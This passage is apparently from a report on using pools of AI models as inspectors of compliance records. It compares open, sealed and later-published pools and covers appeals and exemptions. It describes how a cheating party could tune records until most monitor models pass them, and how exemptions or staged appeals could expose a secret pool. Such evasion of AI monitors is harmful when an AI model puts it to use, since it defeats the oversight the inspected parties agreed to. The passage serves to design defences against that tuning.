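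A lone report should therefore still lead to a closer look, even if the other seven models pass the records, and that look should rely on other evidence, such as a site visit or staff interviews. If the examiners find that model 6 flagged nightly shutdowns and that the shutdowns are real, they can record this, and a later report for the same reason need not trigger another examination. The exemption should cover only the feature they checked. Otherwise, a cheat could get an exemption for something unusual but innocent and use it to hide something else.

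Appeals are also a poor guide to which models are at fault. Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015) describes David Hausman's study of more than 2 million immigration cases. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, but appeals were no more likely to reverse them. These judges also decided faster, which left people less time to find a lawyer, and people without lawyers rarely appeal. The worst decisions may therefore never have reached the appeal board. A small company that cannot afford to contest a report is in a similar position. Hausman suggested reviewing some of the judges' procedural decisions at random, and the parties could likewise send a random share of reports to the whole pool, whether or not anyone appeals.

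The appeal body needs protection as well. In the early 2000s the US government replaced three-member panels with single members for most asylum appeals, and dismissed several members. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the share of appeals decided in the applicant's favour fell from 37% in 2001 to 13% in 2002. They could not say which rate was right, but suspected that the board was no longer an effective check in many cases. The board also kept no statistics on how individual members voted, so nobody could compare them. An inspection agreement should at least require a record of which model gave which verdict on every appeal, even if only the totals are published while the pool is secret.

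### Three pools and one honest party

How much of each want A gets back depends on who holds the models and when.

| | Open pool | Sealed pool | Later-published pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the rules | The text, the instructions, and how each model applies them | The text, and any parts the parties agree to open | The text now, the rest when a model retires |
| Foresee the verdict | The odds, by running every model | Very little without rationed rehearsals | Little, with some clues from retired models |
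| Know that nobody chose the inspector against it | Yes, and A can examine the pool too | Yes for the draw, but A must trust whoever filled the pool | Yes for the draw, and for the pool after the models retire |
| Same treatment as others | Equal odds, and A can measure how far the models disagree | Equal odds, but a neutral body has to measure the disagreement | Equal odds, with the disagreement open to checking later |
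| Contest a verdict | A can rerun the model and the rest of the pool | A neutral body has to do it | A can do it, but perhaps two years late |
| Resist tuning | Weakest | Strongest, if no inspected party filled the pool | Between the two |

An open pool lets the honest company discover before its first inspection that model 6 would report its logs and the other seven would clear them. It can try changes until it finds that the nightly gap is the cause, then log the shutdowns in a way that model 6 accepts or raise the matter with the other party. This resolves most of the problem without an appeal.

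If one model does report a record, though, passes from the other seven are weak evidence that the company is honest, because a cheat with the same eight models would have tuned the record to get that result. Suppose 10% of inspected records hide a violation, and half of those fool exactly seven models. Suppose also that 5% of the honest records have an oddity that makes exactly one model report them. Then about 53% of the records with seven passes and one report hide a violation. These numbers are invented, but the more successful the tuning, the less an honest company can prove by showing that the other models passed its record.

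With a sealed pool, the company cannot foresee or avoid the report, and may have no idea what caused it. If it appeals, however, a neutral body can run the other seven models, and the secrecy makes their verdicts much stronger evidence. Suppose sealing cuts the share of violations that fool exactly seven models from half to 5%. Then, when one model flags a record and the other seven pass it, the chance that the record hides a violation is only one in ten. The appeal depends on a neutral body that both sides trust to run the models, and on a pool that no inspected party filled.

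If the pool is published later, the company can eventually do without the neutral body. Once model 6 retires, the company can run it and show that it reports nightly gaps in anyone's logs. The wait might be as long as two years, so the agreement should provide for correcting the record, undoing reversible penalties, and holding back irreversible ones.

The parties could shorten the wait by publishing a model as soon as someone contests its report and drawing a reserve to replace it. But a cheat could contest reports just to expose the pool one model at a time. Limiting each party to one early publication a year would slow this down. With eight models and two parties, exposing the whole original pool would take at least four years, even if no models retired for other reasons.
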